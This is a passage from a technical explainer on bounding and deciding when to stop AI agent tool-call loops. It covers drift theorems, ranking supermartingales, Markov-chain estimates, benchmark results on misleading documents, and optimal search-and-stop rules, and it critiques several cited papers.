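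Progress often slows down towards the end. Imagine an agent with ten documents to find, whose chance of finding a new one on each call is 10% for every document still missing. With one document left the drift is only 0.1, so the theorem gives a bound of $10/0.1 = 100$ calls. The true average is

$$\frac{10}{10} + \frac{10}{9} + \cdots + \frac{10}{1} \approx 29.3.$$

*Drift Analysis* also covers a *multiplicative drift theorem* for cases like this one, where the average fall is proportional to the work left. Here, the theorem gives a bound of $(1+\ln 10)/0.1 \approx 33$ calls.

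All these theorems bound only the average length of a run. If the average is 24 edits, about 24% of runs could still last more than 100. A limit on the size of each step gives a much stronger bound on long runs. In the testing example, an edit changes the count by at most one. If the edits are independent, *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far a sum of such changes is likely to be from its average, implies that fewer than one run in 1,000 lasts more than 100 edits.

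### A certificate for randomised programs

In the study of randomised programs, a measure of this kind is called a *ranking supermartingale*. A supermartingale is a random quantity that does not rise on average, and it is "ranking" if it falls on average by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ at every step until the program ends. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017) presents ranking supermartingales as the randomised counterpart of ranking functions, which must fall at every step. The harness's count of steps left is a ranking function.

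*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) uses a small program that runs while $x$ is positive. Each pass subtracts 1 from $x$ with probability one half and otherwise adds a random number between 0 and 1, so $x$ falls by $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on average. The last pass can take $x$ almost as low as $-1$, but $x + 1$ is never negative. If $x$ starts at 10, $x + 1$ starts at 11, so the program takes at most $11/0.25 = 44$ passes on average.

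If a program makes only random choices with known odds and its average running time is finite from every state, the average number of steps remaining is a ranking supermartingale, because it falls by one per step on average. Finding a usable formula for it can be very hard. In *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks*, Winkler and Kovács (2025) give a program that starts with $s = 0$ and continues while $s$ is not negative. On pass $n$ it adds either $n+5$ or $-n+3$ to $s$, with equal probability. Although $s$ rises by 4 per pass on average, the steps keep growing, so $s$ always has a reasonable chance of falling below zero, and the average running time is finite. They proved this by bounding how $s$ spreads out, and knew of no explicit ranking supermartingale for the program. So a developer who cannot find a measure that falls has not shown that the loop runs forever.

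*Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops* (Meyer and Giesl, 2025) gives an algorithm that decides whether the average running time of certain simple loops is finite for every input. Each loop picks one of two linear updates at random. The order of the updates must not matter, and both matrices must be diagonalisable, which makes their powers easy to calculate. An agent loop is far outside this class because its updates come from a neural network and a search engine.

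### Finite averages and the worst choice

A finite average running time is a stronger guarantee than ending with probability one. The walk from the first section, which moves left or right with equal chance, ends with probability one but has an infinite average running time. *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (2016) points out that a ranking supermartingale is guaranteed to exist only for programs with a finite average running time, which excludes this walk.

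Another program with an infinite average running time tosses a coin until it gets heads. Each tails quadruples a workload that starts at 1, and after heads the program works through the workload one unit per step. The coin eventually comes up heads and the workload is always finite, so the program ends with probability one. But the workload is $4^k$ with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, which adds $2^k/2$ to the average for each $k$, so the average is infinite. A *lexicographic* ranking supermartingale can certify that such a program ends. It is a list of measures in order of priority, and each step must lower one of them on average without raising any earlier one. Here the first measure is 1 during the coin tosses and 0 afterwards, and the second is the workload.

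An agent's environment often makes choices whose odds nobody knows. Suppose a search service sends each query to one of two indexes. The first returns a missing document half of the time and the second never does. If the service picks between them by a fair coin toss, the drift is 0.25 documents per call, and ten documents take 40 calls on average. If nothing is known about how it picks, a proof has to allow for the second index every time, and then there is no drift and no bound. In general, the average fall has to be at least $\varepsilon$ for the worst available choice:

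$$\max_{\text{choices}} E[r(\text{next state})] \le r(\text{current state}) - \varepsilon.$$

Under this condition, a run that starts with measure $r_0$ takes at most $r_0/\varepsilon$ steps on average, whatever plan the environment follows. In the gambling game in the first section, the average is finite for every plan but no single bound covers all plans, so the game has no ranking supermartingale of this kind.

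The original method lacked this protection. According to *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (2018), the first work on ranking supermartingales left out choices with unknown odds, and later papers proved the method sound against an adversary. A proof can still fix the environment's behaviour in advance. For instance, a theorem in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) concerns one given *scheduler*, a rule that settles all the free choices. Showing that a measure falls under one scheduler does not guarantee that it falls under others.

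Allowing for the worst choice doesn't necessarily make a measure harder to find. Chatterjee and colleagues show that an algorithm can find a measure that is a linear function of the program's variables in polynomial time if the free choices are hostile. If they are friendly, the problem is NP-hard even without randomness. A hostile choice adds one more condition for the measure to satisfy, but with a friendly choice the algorithm must work out which option to rely on.

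### Absorbing Markov chains

If we know the odds, we can calculate the average number of steps exactly. A *Markov chain* is a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. An *absorbing* state is one the process never leaves, such as "finished". If the process can reach an absorbing state from every state, the remaining states are *transient*, which means it eventually leaves them for good.

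Suppose that the search index works, and that the agent has to find the architect of the Sydney Opera House and then the year of his prize. At the first stage, a search finds the architect with probability 0.6. At the second, it finds the year with probability 0.5 and nothing new with probability 0.3. With probability 0.2 it returns a conflicting name, which sends the agent back to the first stage. The matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between the two transient states:

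$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.33 & 2 \\ 0.67 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $Q^k$ are the chances of being in each transient state after $k$ steps. Summing them over all $k$ gives the average number of visits to each state, which is $I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots = (I-Q)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. From the start, the agent spends on average 2.33 steps on the architect and 2 on the year, or 4.33 in total. From the second stage, it needs 2.67 more steps on average. These two totals form a ranking supermartingale, since the average number of steps left falls by one with each step.

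### The 4/δ bound for a model and a verifier

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply such a chain to a loop in which a language model writes code and a verifier tries to prove it correct. The loop has four stages:

1. The model writes the code.
2. The code compiles.
3. The system finds *loop invariants*, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.
4. An automatic logic solver completes the proof.

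Each attempt passes the current stage with probability $\delta$, and after a failure the system tries the same stage again. The proof assumes that $\delta$ is the same at all four stages, never changes and does not depend on earlier attempts. Each stage then takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so

$$E[T] = \frac{4}{\delta}.$$

Elsewhere the paper gives $(4-3\delta)/\delta = 4/\delta - 3$ as the exact average number of steps and $4/\delta$ as a conservative upper bound. The first formula cannot be right if every attempt counts as a step, because at $\delta = 1$ it gives one step, but the system still has to pass four stages. Each stage involves $1/\delta - 1$ failures on average, so $4/\delta - 3$ is the average total number of failures plus one. The row sums of $(I-Q)^{-1}$ for the paper's chain confirm that the average number of steps is $4/\delta$. So do its simulations, which averaged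 8.01 steps at $\delta = 0.5$, where $4/\delta$ is 8 and $4/\delta - 3$ is 5.

The figure of $4/\delta$ is therefore an average and not a ceiling. Dantas and colleagues describe it as a hard limit on costs, but at $\delta = 0.5$ about 36% of runs take more than the average of eight attempts. Their bound on long runs is also wrong. It makes the chance of needing more than $k$ attempts at most a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$, and the constant they specify is 8 when $\delta = 0.5$. For $k = 16$ this gives about 0.01%, while the true chance is about 1%. The correct formula is

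$$P(T>k) = \sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{k}{j}\delta^j(1-\delta)^{k-j},$$

the chance of at most three successes in $k$ attempts. It still shrinks exponentially, but with an extra factor that grows like $k^3$.

The experiments consist of 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Each trial adds up four random numbers drawn from the distribution the theorem assumes, without using a language model or verifier. The close match with $4/\delta$ confirms the arithmetic but does not test the assumptions. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

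The assumption most likely to fail is that every retry has the same chance of success. The typical values of $\delta$ come from published first-attempt success rates, such as 0.36 for loop invariants written by CodeLlama-34b and 0.54 for code repairs by GPT-4. But these rates are averages over many tasks. If a model passes some stage immediately on half of all tasks and can never pass it on the other half, its first-attempt rate is 0.5, yet half of its runs never end. The same problem arises if the code has a real bug that the model cannot find, because a sound verifier will never prove such code correct.

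Dantas and colleagues recognise that $\delta$ may drift during a run, for example as the context fills up. They suggest tracking the recent success rate and, if it falls below 0.3, clearing the context or sampling more randomly. This could help when the model is stuck repeating itself, but not when the tool is broken.

### Fitting a chain to recorded runs

A developer could instead estimate the probabilities from logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a program called TraceToChain that does this in four stages:

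1. It describes every recorded step by features such as the tool used, any error code and whether the step was a retry, and then groups similar steps into a few states.
2. It counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success and to failure. It adds one to every count and converts the counts to probabilities.
3. It compares the result with a chain that also remembers the previous state, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.
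4. It compares the predicted times to success with those of the successful runs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

It accepts the chain only if both checks pass. In tests on simulated data, the timing check passed all 15 sets of runs from a process with a longer memory, but the memory check rejected all 15. Both checks passed all 30 sets from a true Markov chain.

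In the main test, the researchers built seven chains that imitate known agent frameworks and simulated 400 runs from each. TraceToChain used half the runs to fit a chain and the other half to test it. Its predicted chance of success by each step, up to step 50, was within 5.3 percentage points of the observed rate. This shows that the method can recover a Markov chain when there is one. It is still unknown whether real agents' runs resemble a Markov chain, because the researchers had no suitable step-by-step records from real benchmarks.

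TraceToChain is a poor guide to endless runs for two reasons. First, it adds one to every transition count, which gives every state some chance of ending the run, so the fitted chain ends with probability one whatever the logs contain. For example, if the logs contain 1,000 searches with a broken index, each followed by another search, and the fitted chain has five states, TraceToChain would still estimate a 1 in 1,007 chance that a search leads directly to success, and the same for failure. Second, the timing check uses only successful runs, so runs that got stuck cannot affect it.

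A chain fitted while the tools worked does not predict what happens when they fail, because its probabilities describe the agent and its tools together. In the opera house example, the 0.6 chance of finding the architect depends on both the index and the model. If every log comes from a period when the index worked, both checks can pass, and the chain then gives a run about a one in 39 million chance of lasting more than 50 steps. When the index breaks, the chance of finding the architect drops to zero, and the agent stays at the first stage until something else ends the run.

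*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a theorem about how changes to $Q$ affect the chance of eventual success, but it applies only when the largest row sum of $(I-Q)^{-1}$, multiplied by the size of the change, is less than 1. For the broken index this product is $4.33 \times 1.2 = 5.2$, so the theorem does not apply. To predict a run with the broken index, a developer needs logs of runs in which the tool failed.

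### Progress towards refuting a false claim

The theorem in *DRNoise* (2026) concerns agents that may stop too early. DRNoise is a benchmark of 100 research tasks in which a false document offers a shortcut to a wrong answer. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to combine certificates, shipping records and supplier directories. Two separate sets of records lead to the correct supplier, Brindle Components. The "noisy" version of the task adds only one short trade review, which names a different supplier, Orison Fabrication.

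The agents ran in a ReAct-style loop with a limit of 100 iterations. Average accuracy over three runs was:

| Model | Without the false document | With it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy was already low, so its small drop does not show that it is robust. Misleading results can shorten a run. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it. The share of runs in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%.

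Stopping early was only part of the problem. In two runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it. In a single run of the noisy tasks, GPT-5.4 answered 12 correctly. A general instruction to verify its answer raised this to 28, and a specific warning about summaries that state an answer directly raised it to 67. Because the specific warning describes the trap, this result shows that the model can use the records, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar trap.

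The theorem bounds the chance that an agent finds a refutation before it stops. It starts at a point where the agent has seen the false claim but nothing that disproves it, with $B$ searches left. Disproving the claim takes $m$ stages of progress. At every point before that, the chance of stopping is at most $s$, and if the agent continues, the chance that its next search completes at least one stage is at least $p$. The probability of finding a refutation in time is then at least

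$$G = \sum_{t=m}^{B}\binom{t-1}{m-1}\,[(1-s)p]^m\,[(1-s)(1-p)]^{t-m}.$$

Each term is the chance of finishing at exactly search $t$ in the worst case that the assumptions allow. The agent has to continue every time, make progress on $m$ searches and fail to on the other $t-m$. The last search must be one that makes progress, so the other $m-1$ can fall anywhere among the first $t-1$. This is a *negative binomial* distribution. With an unlimited budget the sum becomes

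$$\left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s+(1-s)p}\right)^m,$$

where the fraction is the chance of completing a stage before stopping.

Take $s = 0.1$, $p = 0.5$ and $m = 3$. The guarantee is about 32% with five searches, 53% with ten and $(0.45/0.55)^3 \approx 55\%$ with no limit. Extra budget hardly helps after ten searches, because an agent that has already stopped cannot use it. Lowering the chance of stopping improves the guarantee but makes runs longer when the tools fail. The last column below applies to an agent whose chance of stopping is exactly $s$ at every step:

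| Stopping chance $s$ | Guaranteed chance of a refutation, unlimited budget | Average steps when no search makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 74% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 99.4% | 1,000 |

The theorem sets no minimum chance of stopping, so only the budget $B$ limits the length of a run. It is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast, and the researchers did not measure $s$ or $p$ for any model. As with drift, the conditions must hold at every point the agent can reach, not just on average. Even if the right records exist, $p$ could be zero because the agent may never search for them.

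### When no call makes progress

With the broken index, no search brings the agent closer to the year of Utzon's prize. The drift is zero, so $X_0/d$ gives no finite bound. Every state in the Markov chain leads only to itself, so $I - Q$ is zero and has no inverse. As $\delta$ falls to zero, $4/\delta$ grows without limit. The DRNoise theorem no longer applies, and setting $p = 0$ in its formula shows only that the chance of a refutation is at least zero.

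The agent may still make progress toward deciding whether the tool works. In the previous section, it concluded that the index was broken after seven irrelevant paragraphs. The remaining log-odds distance to the threshold for that conclusion is a ranking function, since each irrelevant paragraph reduces it by the same amount. The distance shrinks only if a broken tool returns such results more often than a working one would.

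The run then needs a way to end that does not depend on progress. The cap in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* provides this, because no signal from the models can switch it off. A constant chance of giving up also works, but when the tools are working it can end far more runs that would have succeeded. In the verifier loop with $\delta = 0.5$, a cap of 17 attempts cuts off 0.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. A 1 in 17 chance of giving up before each attempt gives the same average length of 17 steps when nothing works, but it ends about 38% of the runs that would have succeeded.

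## Stopping when another call is not worth its cost

If every call carries a penalty, the agent can stop when the penalty exceeds the call's expected benefit. The penalty can represent money, computing time or the annoyance of a waiting user. Unlike a step cap or a constant chance of giving up, this rule depends on whether the next call is likely to help. Each useless result is evidence that the tool doesn't work, so it lowers the expected benefit of another call and brings the end of the run closer.

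### What a price guarantees

Suppose an answer is worth $V$, each call costs $c > 0$ and giving up is worth nothing. A search that averages $E[T]$ calls costs $c\,E[T]$ on average and earns at most $V$. The agent could get zero by not searching at all, so the best search satisfies

$$E[T] \le \frac{V}{c}.$$

If an answer is worth 1 and a call costs 0.05, the best search averages at most 20 calls. This limit requires no assumptions about how the tool behaves, but the average is taken over the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the search index is broken, runs with a broken index contribute $0.2 \times E[T \mid \text{broken}]$ to the average, so those runs last at most $20/0.2 = 100$ calls on average. At a 1% chance, the limit is 2,000. If the agent is certain that the index works, this calculation gives no limit on runs with a broken index.

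Operations researchers worked out this theory for searches for lost or hidden objects. MacQueen and Miller (1960), in *Optimal Persistence Policies*, studied whether to start a search and whether to continue it. Iida (1984) credits Chew, and then Ross, with the first work on when to stop looking for a hidden object.

*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) models a search for an object in one of several boxes. The searcher knows the probability $p_i$ that the object is in box $i$, the cost $c_i$ of searching that box, and the probability $\alpha_i$ that a search of the right box finds it. Finding the object earns a reward, and the searcher may quit at any time. If the reward is the same in every box, the best policy is to search the box with the largest $\alpha_i p_i / c_i$ or stop. The model also covers an object that may not exist, by treating nonexistence as an extra box with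 $\alpha_i = 0$. An agent whose search tool may be broken faces the same problem.

Ross also bounds the chance of a long search. If $c$ is the cost of the cheapest search and $D$ is the largest reward minus the cost of one search, the best policy satisfies

$$P(T > n) \le \frac{D}{nc}.$$

With the prices above, this is $0.95/(0.05n) = 19/n$. The bound is weak because it holds for any number of boxes and any probabilities. It also limits the harm from a step cap, since Ross proves that a searcher allowed only $n$ searches does worse by at most $D^2/(nc)$ on average. For a cap of 1,000, that is less than 0.02, or 2% of the value of an answer.

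### Stopping after nine useless results

The exact stopping point is easy to calculate for a single source. Suppose the source works with probability 0.8. If it works, it answers each query independently with probability $q = 0.3$, and if it is broken, it never answers. An answer is worth 1 and each call costs 0.05.

If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the source works, the next call produces an answer with probability $0.3p$. The call pays for itself when $0.3p > 0.05$, which means $p > 1/6$. After a useless result, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

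$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ are therefore multiplied by $1-q = 0.7$ each time. They start at $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and the threshold of $1/6$ corresponds to odds of 0.2.

| Useless results so far | Belief that the source works | Expected gain from one more call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 0.190 |
| 3 | 57.8% | 0.124 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 0.046 |
| 8 | 18.7% | 0.006 |
| 9 | 13.9% | −0.008 |

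The agent makes a ninth call and gives up if that one fails too. The nine-call limit holds in every run, because each call either ends the run with an answer or lowers the agent's belief that the source works by a known amount. If the source does work, the agent still abandons it with probability $0.7^9 \approx 4\%$. Overall, the agent finds an answer in about 77% of runs, makes 4.4 calls on average, and gains an average of 0.55 after subtracting the cost of the calls.

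In general, if the first call is worth making, the agent stops after

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{qV-c}{c}\right)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-q}} \right\rceil$$

useless results, where $p_0$ is the initial belief and the brackets mean rounding up. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Useless results before stopping |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| A call costs 0.005 | 16 |
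| A working source answers 10% of queries | 14 |
| The source works with probability 0.99 | 18 |
| The agent has a guess worth 0.6 | 5 |
| A call is free, or the source certainly works | No limit |

The fifth row fits the earlier question about the Sydney Opera House, where the agent was already 60% sure that Jørn Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 2003. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, answering from memory is worth 0.6. A successful search would add only 0.4, so the agent should stop searching the index sooner.

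The limit grows slowly as the cost of a call falls, but only because the agent knows how often a working source answers. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982) study a search in which the object may be absent and the sensor's power is also uncertain. Suppose an agent considers every answer rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $n$ useless results, the chance that the next call succeeds is then $1/(n+2)$. At a cost of 0.05 per call, the agent stops after 18 useless results, and at 0.005 it stops after 198. Ruling out a source that rarely answers takes many more calls because it looks much like a broken one.

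### When looking one step ahead is enough

The calculation above compared stopping now with making exactly one more call, and that comparison is enough to decide when to stop. Once the belief is below $1/6$, every further useless result lowers it again, so each later call would also cost more than its expected benefit. A longer search therefore can't do better than stopping now. Above $1/6$, making one more call and then stopping is better than stopping immediately.

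*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives the general condition. A problem is *monotone* if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later step whatever happens. The one-step rule is optimal for monotone problems with a limited number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, a further condition is needed, for instance that the problem's value is the limit of the values of ever longer capped versions. In the chapter's example of why this is needed, a game pays $1/(n+1)$ for stopping after $n$ steps and 2 for never stopping. Under the one-step rule, the player stops immediately and receives 1 instead of 2. In the search problem, a positive price and a limited reward exclude such cases, as Ross's bound on the loss from a cap shows.

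With two sources, the problem may not be monotone. In one of Ross's examples, recast here for an agent, the answer is in database A with probability 0.4 and in database B with probability 0.6. A always returns the answer if it holds it, while B does so 65% of the time. An answer is worth 1 and each query costs 0.5. On average, one query to A loses 0.10 and one query to B loses 0.11. Querying A, then B if A fails, loses 0.01, but allowing a second query to B if the first fails gives an average gain of about 0.02. A failure at A makes the agent certain that the answer is in B, so the useless result raises the value of the next call.

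Ross used this example to refute the conjecture that with $m$ boxes it is enough to look $m$ steps ahead. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* proves that $m$ steps are enough under a certain condition on the penalty for giving up, even if the object may be somewhere the searcher cannot look.

A call can be worth making even when it can't produce an answer. Ross gives an example in which the best first move is to pay to search a box with no reward, because failing to find the object there shows that the other box is probably worth searching. An agent can test its source in a similar way, with a query whose answer it already knows. Suppose this test reveals for certain whether the source works and costs 0.05, like any other call. If the source is broken, the agent gives up at once. If it works, the agent keeps searching until it gets an answer, which takes $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ calls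 on average. The expected gain rises from 0.55 to $0.8 \times (1 - 0.05/0.3) - 0.05 \approx 0.62$. However, passing the test makes the agent certain that the source works, which removes the limit on the run, so the agent never stops if the source breaks afterwards.

### Sources that may recover

A failed search service often comes back. Suppose that after each useless result a broken source recovers with probability $r$, and that a working source never breaks. The agent first lowers its belief because of the useless result and then raises it to allow for a recovery:

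$$p_{\text{next}} = p' + r(1-p') = \frac{p(1-q) + r(1-p)}{1-pq}.$$

The belief settles where $p_{\text{next}} = p$. Multiplying out gives

$$qp^2 - (q+r)p + r = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (qp - r)(p-1) = 0.$$

The solutions are $p = 1$, where the agent is certain that the source works, and $p = r/q$. The formula for $p_{\text{next}}$ implies that each useless result multiplies the ratio $(p - r/q)/(1-p)$ by $(1-q)/(1-r)$. If $r < q$, this factor is less than 1, so the ratio tends to zero and the belief approaches $r/q$ from any starting point below 1.

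At that belief, the next call succeeds with probability $(r/q) \times q = r$. In a long run of failures, answers can come only as fast as recoveries do. If $rV > c$ and the agent starts with a belief above $r/q$, every call is worth its price however many have failed, and the best policy is to search forever. If $rV < c$, the belief eventually falls below the threshold and stays there, so the one-step rule is still optimal. With the earlier prices and a starting belief of 80%:

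| Recovery chance $r$ | Belief approaches | Useless results before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9 |
| 0.02 | 6.7% | 11 |
| 0.04 | 13.3% | 15 |
| 0.049 | 16.3% | 22 |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | No limit |

If an agent assumes $r = 0.1$ and is right about the source, it gets an answer with probability one and makes only 5.3 calls on average. But if the source is permanently dead, the agent's belief stays near one third and it searches forever. The developer in an earlier section, who was sure that a failed index would eventually recover, is in the same position.

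The agent can fix this by allowing for a permanent failure. Suppose it starts with an 80% belief that the source works, 10% that it has a temporary fault with $r = 0.1$, and 10% that it has failed permanently. Useless results now count against the first two possibilities, and the agent stops after 12 of them.

The one-step rule can also stop too early if the agent knows that the source has just gone down. The next call will certainly fail, so under the rule the agent gives up. But with $r = 0.1$, a recovery takes 10 calls on average and an answer another 3.3, so persisting gains $1 - 0.05 \times 13.3 \approx 0.33$ on average. If recovery depends on elapsed time instead of the number of calls, the agent would do better to wait before trying again. *Optimum Search for Objects Having Unknown Arrival Times* (Blachman and Proschan, 1959) studies a related problem in missile defence, where objects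 appear at random times and stay until a scan detects them. In that setting, an empty scan is little help in predicting what the next one will find.

### Confidence thresholds that fall with time

The earlier agents that collected evidence for and against a claim stopped at a fixed level of confidence, such as 95%. Stopping at a fixed level is not the best rule when the source may carry no signal.

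Suppose a tool is informative with probability one half and otherwise returns noise. When informative, it favours the correct answer 62.2% of the time. The agent must eventually answer "yes" or "no". A correct answer earns 1 point, and each call deducts 0.02. The agent starts with 50% confidence in each answer. One result would raise its chance of being right to about 56%, an expected gain of about 0.06 points, so the call is well worth making.

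Now suppose that after 100 results, 50 favour each answer. The agent's confidence is again 50%, but a long tie is much more likely if the tool returns noise, so the probability that the tool is informative has fallen to about 4%. One more result would raise the agent's chance of being right by only half a percentage point. A longer search is not worthwhile either, because even certainty about what an informative tool would show adds at most 2.2 points, which is less than the cost of two calls. The agent should therefore call the tool at the start but guess after the long tie, even though its confidence is the same in both cases.

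Perception researchers found the same effect in decisions about noisy images. In experiments with moving dots, some trials have a clear direction of motion and others have almost none, and the viewer is not told which to expect. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, computed the best thresholds for such a mixture with dynamic programming. The confidence required for a decision falls during a trial, because a viewer who is still undecided is probably facing a weak signal. From the choices of two monkeys and six people, they also inferred that the cost of waiting rises during a trial, which lowers the threshold further. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, also obtained a falling threshold, but theirs falls because the deadline is unpredictable.

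### Estimating the value of a call in real agents

In the examples so far, the agent knew the probabilities. Language-model agents have to estimate them, and researchers have tried this for several decisions similar to stopping.

In the work of Shaikh on handing tasks to a larger model, the small model's belief $b$ that it will succeed takes the place of the belief that a source works. Let $\kappa$ be the price of a step, $h$ the price of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $a$ the larger model's accuracy. The lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards is

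$$V_t(b) = \min\{\,h + (1-a)L,\;\; \kappa + E[V_{t+1}(b_{\text{next}})]\,\}.$$

The first option is to hand over and the second is to continue. At the last step, the small model either hands over or submits its answer, and submitting has an expected loss of $(1-b)L$. *Dynamic programming* starts at this step and works backwards to the first. Shaikh proves that the best policy at each step is to hand over when $b$ is below some threshold, but the threshold can rise or fall over time. An earlier draft claimed that it always rises, but Shaikh found a counterexample and retracted the claim.

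In a simulation, a small model that wrote 40-token answers with 60% accuracy could hand tasks over to a larger model with 90% accuracy. The best threshold for handing over stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it rose to 75%. Waiting had little downside and brought more evidence, so there was little reason to hand over early. A simpler rule, which compared handing over immediately with finishing the answer alone, handed over 62% of tasks at the first token.

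| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Hand over now or finish alone | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Dynamic program | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The dynamic program barely beat a well-chosen constant threshold. Errors in the belief mattered much more. When 30% of the failing tasks produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The accuracies of the last three policies in the table are inflated because the simulated larger model is equally accurate on easy and hard tasks.

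Shaikh's test with real models used a constant threshold, so it tested the belief but not the dynamic program. On 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. Handing over from the small model to the larger one partway through an answer solved 74.7%, with slightly fewer tokens than the small model used alone. Waiting for complete answers before choosing which to hand over solved 75.0%, but used 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These totals count tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters and needs more computation per token.

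Handing the task to a larger model also doesn't determine when to stop searching. If the index is broken, the larger model gets the same irrelevant paragraphs about lighthouses. Unless it can answer from its training, its accuracy $a$ on that task is low, and a policy that assumes $a$ is 90% will hand over the task for no benefit.

In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how many tools to give an agent in the first place. Their program, CAM-DF, takes a list of tools ranked by relevance and selects the cutoff. The payoff is 1 if the chosen tools include everything the task requires, minus a penalty for each tool. If tools contribute independently, a tool is worth including when its value divided by its cost exceeds the penalty per unit of cost, the same comparison as for a single call. Ranking tools by value alone can therefore go wrong, because a slightly less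 useful tool may have a much lower cost.

Many tasks need several tools together. The first tool is then no use on its own, so a one-step comparison would stop before choosing any. CAM-DF avoids this by learning from the difference between the payoff of stopping and the best payoff of any longer list of tools, and it gives mistakes more weight in training when that difference is large.

Feng and colleagues tested the approach on 1,343 tasks in five domains. On 67 retail tasks with equal tool costs, CAM-DF had an average payoff of 0.400. Giving every task the same number of tools yielded 0.277 when they chose that number using separate tasks, and would have yielded at most 0.300 with the best number in hindsight. Choosing the best cut-off for each task would have yielded 0.513. In live runs, CAM-DF gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven information-gathering tools. The agent completed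 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, but the test was too small to show that this improvement was real. On telephone-support tasks with unequal costs, CAM-DF's payoff was −0.001 and every other practical method's was lower, so choosing no tools would have done at least as well.

CAM-DF makes its choice before any tool runs, so useless results can't change it. It also limits the number of tools but not the number of calls, so an agent with access to a single broken index can still query it forever.

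Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, examine whether a model should use a tool once on a given question. They distinguish *need* (whether the model would do badly without the tool) from *utility* (how much the tool changes its score). A call is worth making if its utility exceeds its cost. They measured need and utility by running seven models on six sets of questions, with and without a tool (web search or a calculator).

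On 500 questions that asked models to describe people, places and other entities, the factual accuracy scores were:

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself (share of questions searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
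| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |

Two of these models made no real decision, since one never searched and the other always did. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers that were poor without it but worsened 32% of those that were already good. The last column gives the result of choosing the better of two answers after seeing both scores, so no real policy could be sure of reaching it.

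Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict need from a model's internal activations. When the agent could search on only 40% of the entity questions, this classifier raised the scores of five of the six open models and left the sixth unchanged. The comparison favours the classifier because it ranked all the questions by need, while the model's own choices counted in the order the questions came. On a set of hard arithmetic problems with no limit on calls, the classifier lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. Similar classifiers for utility brought only small and inconsistent gains.

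This is a serious problem for an agent whose tool has failed. Need depends only on the model and the question, so it is as high after the ninth irrelevant result about a lighthouse as before the first search, while the utility of another call falls. A controller that searches whenever the model needs help would therefore query the broken index forever. It would have to track utility to know when to stop, and Wu and colleagues found utility hard to predict.

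### Checking that costs nothing

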